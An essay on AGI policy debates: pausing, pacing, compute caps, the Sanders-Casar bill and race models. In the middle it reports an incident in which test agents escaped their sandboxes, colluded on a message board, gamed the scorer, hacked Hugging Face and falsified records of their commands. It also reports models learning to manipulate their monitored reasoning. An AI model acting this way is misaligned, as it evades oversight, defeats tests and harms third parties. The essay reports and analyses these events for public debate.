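# Is the choice over AGI between stopping and racing, or between different ways of proceeding?

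## AGI, the race to build it, and two ways of putting the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive or economically valuable work. Several companies are trying to build it. Many of their leaders agree with the people who want them to stop that building it could lead to catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They disagree about what the choice is. Some think it is whether to stop or let the race continue. Others think development will or should continue, and that the real choice is who builds AGI, under which rules and by which methods.

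Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the term for AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, some of its leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke openly of AGI's arrival. Whether they were right matters less to the debate over danger than it might seem. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published that same week, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) pointed out that a system can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them.

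Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The route to it that worries people most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is, like OpenAI, a frontier developer, meaning a company or state project that trains models at or near the most capable level of its time. He describes recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. The mild end includes things Anthropic has done for years, such as having models write code that filters data. At the far end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei says AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must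 Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

### Why people who fear AGI build it

Amodei's answer starts with medicine. He left biology for AI in 2014 because he expected AI to become the most effective way of finding treatments, as he recalls in the essay that Lifland was answering. His reason for building it himself, despite his worries, is that other people can build it too, some of them under authoritarian governments, and that a careful company near the front can change how its rivals behave. It can publish safety techniques for them to copy and win recruits by behaving responsibly, which gives competitors a reason to do the same. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He concedes that it works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

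Pachocki says that around 2017 OpenAI's researchers concluded that progress came mostly from computing power, and that they would need a great deal of it to stay at the frontier, where they could influence what AGI does to the world. The same reasoning now leads OpenAI to aim its research at recursive self-improvement. Yet Pachocki stresses that he does not necessarily think researchers collectively should greatly accelerate the field. He is steering OpenAI in this direction because he thinks it would otherwise fall behind and lose its influence. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, describes the same problem, in which no company or country dares to slow down alone.

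A less flattering explanation is financial interest. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei deplores, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to grant that the worry is genuine. But Amodei would have reason to act the same way out of conviction or for money, so an outsider can't tell from his conduct which one motivates him.

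### The 2023 letter and the pause that did not happen

The demand to stop reached a wide public on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and binding on all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, while policymakers would speed up work on regulators, audits and liability rules. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, explained that the letter did not ask for a ban on all AI research or on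 systems already on the market.

The pause never happened, and governments did not impose one. The letter bound nobody, and because the pause had to include every key actor, each had a reason to wait for the others. According to the design company ZURB, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the letter as clueless about technical nuance. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he objects that nobody could say what to do with the extra months. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any real extent, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

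That is a fair objection to half of the plan. Researchers probably would have learned less about misbehaving agents in 2023 than they can now. But setting up a regulator or an auditing profession takes years and doesn't require a deceptive model to study.

In mid-2023, within the six months that the signatories had asked for, an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced Pachocki that training reasoning models would scale. (Reasoning models work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.) He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves within their lifetimes. It isn't clear that the proposed pause would have applied to this work, because it covered the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and an early experiment with a new training method might well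 have been below that threshold.

Public attention drifted too. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* says that "we moved on" and that people started using AI for work, for school and for planning their children's birthday parties.

### What changed in the summer of 2026

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now does a growing part of the work of building its next generation. OpenAI announced in early September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

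His other reason is that in July 2026 AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, from inside OpenAI. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, and no human had told these ones to do it. The fullest independent account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published it on 26 August with a contractor for the safety organisation Redwood Research.

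OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent worked in its own sealed-off virtual computer and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or the other agents. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents got around this and used an improvised message board to help one another cheat. Within four hours they had a method that produced the answer to any task in the test. They carried on because they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer checked for cheating and would reject their answers. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The campaign added nothing to their scores.

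OpenAI's security staff noticed odd activity on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part in the affair two days later. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had seen agents using a message board as early as late May, but that the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know of the board. It also reports no effect on its customers' data.

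The damage was small, but the agents' conduct frightened people. They divided up the labour, ended their own runs to gather information for what they called the "collective", and found a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Amodei fears a next swarm that is more capable but no better behaved, which he thinks might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

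Some of the details are less frightening. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and their test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. The investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the breach. Still, the episode is hard to dismiss as one company's bad luck. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training agents to work in teams, which it does because teams of agents are useful, and Amodei says that similar but milder incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

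OpenAI delayed some of its frontier training runs in response. Then, on 6 September, Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*. Based on internal results, he has "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, and he doubts that anyone is prepared for what would follow. Developers grow these systems more than they design them, he explains. They repeat a simple optimisation step using vast computing power and get something whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, so it depends on how the AI's training carries over to situations it has never met. There is no satisfactory theory of how that happens. In July, for instance, the agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people while they broke into other companies' computers.

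OpenAI has guarded against such surprises mainly by monitoring the model's written reasoning, on the theory that a model has no incentive to hide bad intentions there as long as nobody trains it on that reasoning. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and are much smarter than before even without writing any of it down.

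The best argument he can find for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence, since protecting computer systems and people from other AI will take powerful AI. He doesn't think this justifies racing at all costs, which he calls absurd. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants developers to direct automated research towards safety and coordinate on slowing down where necessary, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. He does not propose stopping. Two days after the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic over the race between the two companies, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause."

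### Whether, or how

Amodei published his own call for a slowdown the following weekend, and Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November and states the ways-of-proceeding framing about as plainly as anyone has. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do, "so the question was not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He thought it was fundamentally wrong to imagine building AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, as some people did. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards. Whether its makers lose control of it depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices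 can make the risks very small.

From there he concludes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. These mostly support "undesirable". The case for "infeasible" has to come from elsewhere, usually from the claim, which Bessent went on to make, that China would not pause.

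Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, instead asks of the worried companies: "why not just stop?" In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) holds that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die". The book's central claim, which The Decoder quotes, covers "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", so on this view a conscientious developer gets the same result as a reckless one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, adds that stopping is the obvious thing to do if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, and that anyone who carries on needs a very good reason.

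In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) uses an analogy to explain why these critics wouldn't settle for going more slowly. You are driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei proposes slowing down to 50. Häggström objects, "You need to stop the car!" After reading the November essay and the modest first steps Anthropic offered in it, he changed the 50 to 85 km/h.

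If developers can't tell how close they are to a catastrophe, slowing down only postpones it. Amodei thinks they can tell a good deal, and more every month, because they can learn so much from today's models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. If he is right, slowing down is very valuable because it gives them time to learn more.

The two positions are also less absolute than they sound. Soares's prediction is about current techniques, so a different way of building AGI could in principle change it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Some people don't fit either framing. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China, but he would resume, as slowly as the competition allowed, if China seemed determined to race regardless. He and Amodei disagree largely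 about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

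## What halting, pausing, slowing, pacing and racing mean

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI, the US Treasury Secretary says America can't, and more than a thousand people who build it have asked for something that many of them would not call a pause. It is hard to tell how far they disagree without knowing what the measure each has in mind would restrain, whom it would bind, what would trigger it, how long it would last and what would end it. It might restrain the training of new models, research, the supply of compute (the processing power that models need) or deployment (releasing models for people to use).

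### The five terms

A halt ends work towards AGI or superintelligence with no set date for resuming. A pause has a stated end, which can be a date, like the six months in the 2023 letter, or a condition. The two can look the same at first, and a pause becomes a halt if nobody can meet its condition. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have joined a call, quoted in a draft bill by the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026), for a prohibition on superintelligence that is "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely. Most people would call that a ban, but by the five questions it is a pause because it has a condition for ending, even though that condition may never be met.

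A slowdown is any reduction in the rate of capability progress below what it would otherwise be, so whether a policy counts as one depends on a forecast. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, as saying that the slowdown he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind is temporary and would leave progress much faster than it is today. Mowshowitz also quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who expects that once AI does all of the research, a jump like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 will take a day at most, instead of three to six months. If an agreement allowed one such jump a month, AI would advance three to six times as fast as before, but about a thirtieth as fast as Hammond expects. The agreement would be an enormous slowdown if Hammond is right, but it would not be a slowdown if each jump would have taken two months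 anyway.

Pacing is the 2026 term for a deliberate, coordinated slowdown in which development continues at a rate that safety work can match. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not bolting on a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 mph to 10,000, at least until someone can switch the engine off. One supporter of pacing whom Mowshowitz quotes admits to having no idea how to measure the speed limit, and adds that a pause raises much the same problem.

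Racing is choosing speed mainly to stay ahead of rivals or catch them. Because the definition depends on motive, a developer can move fast without racing, for example because it wants new medicines, or race slowly because it is short of chips. President Trump talks about AI as a race, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he said in September, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the Google engineer Robert O'Callahan (2026) asks where the finish line is, and whether somebody wins when human unemployment reaches 100%, or when an AI that its makers hope they still control takes over the world.

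### What the AI companies' employees asked for

O'Callahan signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The signatories argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need the option to buy time, but nobody dares to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

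The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to use them. They named no speed, date or danger level at which anyone would have to, so people who want quite different things could sign the same text. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban in the near future. A colleague who signed as Vie McCoy opposes stopping and promises to fight any attempt to make a pause permanent. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause".

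The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list from the first evening has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. One is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. This was a smaller change of position than it may seem, because OpenAI had already called in June for an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

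The signatories were a small minority of staff, about 4% across the three companies. Andrew Trask compared the names on the website with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed (546 of 5,567), along with 3.3% of OpenAI's (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's (199 of 10,219). The last figure is probably too high, because some who signed as Google employees work elsewhere in Google. On the other hand, the headcounts include sales staff and recruiters, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. We can't tell from these figures what the other 96% think, and some of them may never have seen the statement.

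The government they addressed has shown little interest in the international part of the request. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly again that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. By the end of July O'Callahan was already answering the objection that China makes cooperation impossible. He argued that control over AI is as much in the Chinese government's interest as anyone's, and that the leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. That is true of the models they release, but it doesn't help much with a model that a company is training in private.

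### Soares's objections and Mowshowitz's replies

Nate Soares went through the statement clause by clause and judged it decent by the standards of 2024. According to its opening, AI could help create a much better future, but this outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares objects that experts, as he reads them, disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers were having that argument about it. Mowshowitz, who reprints the criticism with his own answers, agrees that this is the statement's softest sentence. Soares objects more strongly to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because he thinks it implies that AI is a grand good thing that needs a little extra care. Mowshowitz finds this reaction too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside".

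Soares largely welcomes the admission that society might need to buy time and the plain warning that automated research could outrun control. He objects mainly to the signatories' stated purposes for that time, which are addressing "emerging risks", developing security measures and strengthening oversight. He suspects that ordinary readers will take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of a test environment, while many signatories mean machines that replace humanity. He also considers human security measures futile once recursive self-improvement is well under way. Mowshowitz replies that the vagueness is deliberate and correct. He thinks security and oversight help somewhat, and that nobody claimed they would be enough.

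Soares calls "pace" a weasel word and would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz calls "pace" a very strong move. He strongly agrees with Soares's version and is sad that the organisers didn't use it, but he supports their decision because the word "stop" would have lost them a lot of signatures.

Mowshowitz is probably right about the signatures. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that when Sanders introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence outright, some AI company employees endorsed that too. One was Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who had also signed the July statement. But the report mentions only "a number of" employees, while over a thousand signed the statement. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one word, since the bill also threatens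 people with prison. Soares has a point about the drawback, though. In an open letter to three chief executives on 10 August, Sanders (2026) described the statement as a call for "a pause button" and demanded that they press it. The statement can be read that way, or as Ball's acceleration with a speed limit.

### A ban, a cap and a conditional pause

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on the 23rd. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. How much the ban covers depends on the wording of its definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On that wording, the ban would have started at AGI, which some of OpenAI's leaders were proclaiming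 had arrived that same month. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, used "surpass" instead. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill itself sets the threshold at a system that beats humans in most domains, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

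The pause would apply to systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department, would have to submit their plans before development, and could not release a system without final approval. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. It would bind only people and companies under American law, although it would oblige the government to seek agreements with other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to a compulsory pause at home without such an agreement.

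The pause ends when officials have been hired and have written rules, whether or not anyone has learned how to control the systems. An administration could therefore shorten the pause by staffing the department quickly and writing lax rules, or prolong it for years by leaving posts empty. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to Sanders by asking "Pause to do what?", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

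An unconditional compute cap is simpler, because governments forbid any training run above a fixed number of operations without waiting for evidence that a particular model is dangerous. Inspectors can count chips and estimate operations, which makes a cap hard to evade. Its weakness is that better algorithms get more out of the same compute. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 3.2 a year (half an order of magnitude), a cap of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 10²³ within four years to keep the same abilities out of reach.

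A conditional pause depends on danger instead of size. Developers may continue until a model reaches a set level on standard tests, such as tests of its ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running there. They must then stop making models more capable until they can show that the harm won't follow. The case for waiting is that safety researchers get to study more powerful models first, and that people are readier to accept a long pause when they can see the danger. It also doesn't require anyone to give up what they are already doing. But it works only if the tests detect the danger before it arrives, and tests are much easier to dispute than a count of operations. Before the Hugging Face attack, Mowshowitz favoured a version in which the law would make any laboratory that failed safety requirements stop frontier training until it could pass them.

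| | *Pacing the Frontier* | Sanders and Casar's bill | Unconditional compute cap | Conditional pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it restrain? | Nothing yet; the tools would apply to automated AI research | Superintelligence, and for a time all systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | Training runs above a fixed size | Work on more capable models |
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody | People and companies under US law | Developers in the countries that adopt it | Any developer whose model reaches the threshold |
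| What triggers it? | Left open | Becoming law | Becoming law | A dangerous result on agreed tests |
| How long does it last? | Left open | The ban is permanent, the pause temporary | Indefinitely | As long as the safeguards fall short |
| What ends it? | Left open | For the pause, a staffed department with clear rules | Repeal or a replacement regime | Evidence that the harm won't follow |

### Whether anyone has to choose between stopping and racing

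In his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe", the philosopher William James called a choice forced if there is no way to avoid making it, and avoidable otherwise. Choosing whether to go out with or without your umbrella is avoidable, because you can stay at home, but choosing whether to accept a truth or go without it is forced. James adds that waiting for more evidence does not get anyone out of a forced choice, because while they wait they go without whatever accepting would have brought them.

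The choice between halting and not halting is forced, because a government that has not made up its mind about AGI is letting development continue. The stop-or-race framing is logically wrong because that choice, like the one about the umbrella, is not forced. A developer can instead carry on at a speed that its rivals don't determine. All four columns of the table describe attempts to do something other than race, and only the ban in Sanders's bill is meant to be a permanent stop.

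Its defenders can fall back on James's other distinction, between live and dead options. An option is live if both alternatives appeal to the person as real possibilities, which James measured by willingness to act. The same proposal can be live for Sanders and dead for Trump. For a policy decision, it makes sense to also require that the agent could take the option and has some reason to take it. Otherwise it is too easy to confuse "we can't" with "we won't". When the Treasury Secretary of the United States, which has the leading laboratories, says "We can't pause", he is partly describing his own government's unwillingness to pause.

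Willingness can also change what is possible. James imagined a train full of individually brave passengers who let a few robbers loot them because each fears being shot before anyone else joins in. If each believed that the whole carriage would rise too, they would all rise. The AI companies describe their own situation in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among them that no laboratory can slow down alone. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the others do. He argues that things have become so dangerous that stopping is rational even for a single laboratory, and that the first to stop makes it easier for the rest. He acknowledges that his conclusion depends on how large the danger is. In August Mowshowitz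 did not yet agree with him but was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

### Speed and direction

Speed is how quickly capabilities grow. Direction covers which methods developers use, who the developers are, what rules they follow and how much of their effort goes into safety. A developer that shuts down a fifth of its chips slows down without changing direction. If it instead moves those chips from capability research to alignment, its capabilities grow more slowly and it also learns more about controlling them. The AI Futures Project, whose Plan A sets out a joint slowdown, has suggested requiring developers to devote a minimum share of compute to safety as one way to pace American AI. A developer can also change direction without changing speed, for instance by letting outside auditors in.

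A pause stops development temporarily, but somebody still has to decide what researchers may do in the meantime and what they must show before they start again. Sanders and Casar's bill would follow its pause on advanced AI with a licensing system, and Casar looks forward to medical breakthroughs from the AI that the bill wouldn't restrict. That is a way of proceeding, even if it begins with a stop. Amodei's "how" question therefore covers most of what people mean by a pause, but not a halt.

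The choice could still reduce to stopping or racing in two ways. The slower paths might be unstable, so that everybody is racing again after a company rewrites its threshold or a rival finds a way around the cap. That would be a poor argument for a halt, because a halt is at least as exposed to a rival who cheats. Or the slower paths might hold but lead to the same outcome as racing, which is closer to Soares's view. If any superintelligence built with current techniques kills everyone, then one built slowly with those techniques does too, and the extra time helps only if it produces different techniques or a decision to stop.

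### Hard cases

A company that promises to pause if its models develop a dangerous ability may never trigger that condition. The ability may never appear, in which case the promise was insurance that was never needed. But if the company set the threshold out of reach or moved it whenever a model came close, it was racing all along. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases, so an outsider has to ask who runs the tests and who can change the threshold.

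In his August letter, Sanders quoted pledges from three companies. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause scaling if it outstripped the company's safety procedures, Meta had promised in 2025 to stop development if it could not mitigate a critical risk, and OpenAI had promised that same year to "halt further development" at a "critical" threshold until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders declared that the moment to act on these pledges had come. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that policies like these set conditions for halting, but also that developers may update them as they learn more. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI invoked its critical threshold for Astra that August. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but it had no interest in an extended pause, and it released GPT-6 Astra in early September. OpenAI could say that it had met its condition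 because the safeguards were in place by then, but it was also the one that decided whether the condition was met.

A cap on compute that lets research continue is a slowdown of uncertain size. Sanders introduced a bill of this kind in March, before his bill on superintelligence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists several ways for a facility to be covered, one of which is a power load above 20 megawatts together with high-performance servers or liquid cooling. Developers could still train models in existing data centres, and researchers could keep looking for better algorithms. They would have more reason to do so, so the cap would also change the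 direction of research. A limit on total compute does hold back automated research more than a limit on single training runs, because thousands of AI systems doing research would need chips to run on.

Finally, a company that stops training new models but keeps selling its existing ones has paused or halted in the sense that matters most for AGI, provided that its existing agents aren't designing the successor. If they are, the company has stopped one stage of development while it prepares for the next. In the summer of 2026, the US government tried roughly the reverse, restraining deployment but leaving companies free to train. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents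 that carried it out were still being tested inside OpenAI.

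## The argument that AGI cannot be stopped

When Bessent rejected a pause in September, he gave a reason: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead in AI, he added, "then nothing else matters", as Axios quotes him. Executives reason about rival companies in much the same way. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. AGI is worth so much that many companies and countries will try to build it.
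2. Whoever stops alone only loses ground to the others.
3. The rivals will not stop together.
4. So somebody will build AGI.
5. So the only choice left is who builds it and how.

People can accept the argument that AGI cannot be stopped without thinking that AGI is safe, which is probably why it appeals to those who are building AGI despite fearing it.

### Whether valuable technologies always get built

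A lot of money is at stake. In late July, Axios put the share of the American stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%, with a record third of the country's wealth invested in those shares. But people expected a fight over AI long before this much money was involved. Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the computer scientist Vernor Vinge was arguing by 1993 that superintelligent machines offered such large gains that people would do anything to build them first.

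In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". On this view, technologies such as AGI arrive sooner or later, and neglect only delays them. Bostrom's reasoning is that if nobody funds the direct route to a capability, general progress in instruments and understanding will eventually open another route, or make the direct one so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

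Bostrom does not claim to know that the conjecture is true. It would be false if some capability were physically possible but too hard ever to reach, or if people could develop some important technology but never did, even though other scientific work continued. Advocates of a permanent halt want the second outcome for AGI, so anyone who cites the conjecture against them is assuming the point in dispute.

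Even if the conjecture is true, it supports a much weaker claim than people in this debate usually mean by "somebody will build AGI." It includes no dates, so it is compatible with a halt lasting two hundred years. Bostrom also points out that having a capability doesn't imply using it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and culture in place at the time. Someone who accepts all of this could still want AGI to come much later.

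History offers more evidence that technologies can be restrained than many people in AI assume. Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that economic forces are weaker than they look, even where nobody resists them. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have deliberately held back out of concern for safety or ethics.

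Recombinant DNA is the example that AI researchers mention most. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to splice genes from one organism into another organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments, met at Asilomar in California, and agreed on guidelines that still prohibited certain kinds of work. As with AGI, the people who understood the technology best warned of its dangers before anyone had been hurt. But the field was small and mostly academic, and no company's survival depended on the next experiment. The moratorium was also short and ended in rules for continuing the research, so it is a good precedent for a pause followed by regulation but not a precedent for a halt.

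Human cloning and the genetic modification of children are better evidence that restraint can last. Countries barely pursue either, even though they have no explicit agreement to hold back and Grace thinks that pursuing them would make a country more competitive. China has held back as the West has, and it imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. These technologies differ from AI in that most people find cloning repugnant. The competitive advantage would also take a generation to appear, since the children have to grow up, whereas a new AI model can start earning money on the day of its release.

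In medicine and energy, regulators have held back products with obvious benefits. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nuclear power, which like AGI combines great economic value with fear of a catastrophe, has spread far more slowly than it could have. But a country that holds back these technologies can burn gas or buy a vaccine developed elsewhere, and it does not fall under the power of a neighbour that moved first.

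Weapons come closer to AGI in that respect. Most countries have renounced biological weapons, which could harm whoever used them, as an uncontrolled AI could. But Grace wonders whether these weapons are not very useful, and they have no commercial market. The Soviet Union also ran a huge secret programme after signing the treaty that banned them. The world has done impressively well at limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons, but only after several had built them.

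AGI appears to offer quick profits, military power and a large reward for being first, and none of these technologies offered all three. The cases show that valuable technologies are not always built as fast as possible, but they leave open whether AGI will be.

Grace also argues, without relying on history, that a technology that kills its owner has no value to its owner. People everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If AGI were that dangerous to whoever built it, spreading good information might be enough to stop most people from building it. But the builders would have to believe the danger was that great. Many of them think the danger is serious but the chance of success is good, so they still consider AGI worth having.

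### What a cautious team loses

The best-known model of a race to AGI comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

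A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows exactly how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen the safety level *s*. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, or overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ, the probability that the follower's AI would then work. The follower will leave the leader alone as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to overtake, which is its lead divided by the enmity, up to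 a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows total safety. If a leader with a lead of 0.1 insisted on total safety, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.5 from letting the leader win and nearly 0.9 from cutting its own precautions to overtake. The leader would then have to cut its precautions too, and the two would keep responding to each other's cuts until the leader's safety level reached 0.2.

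The chance of disaster rises with both the number of teams and the enmity between them. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an overall chance of about 42% for two teams with an enmity of 0.5. Either increasing the number of teams to five or raising the enmity to 1 brings it to about 67%.

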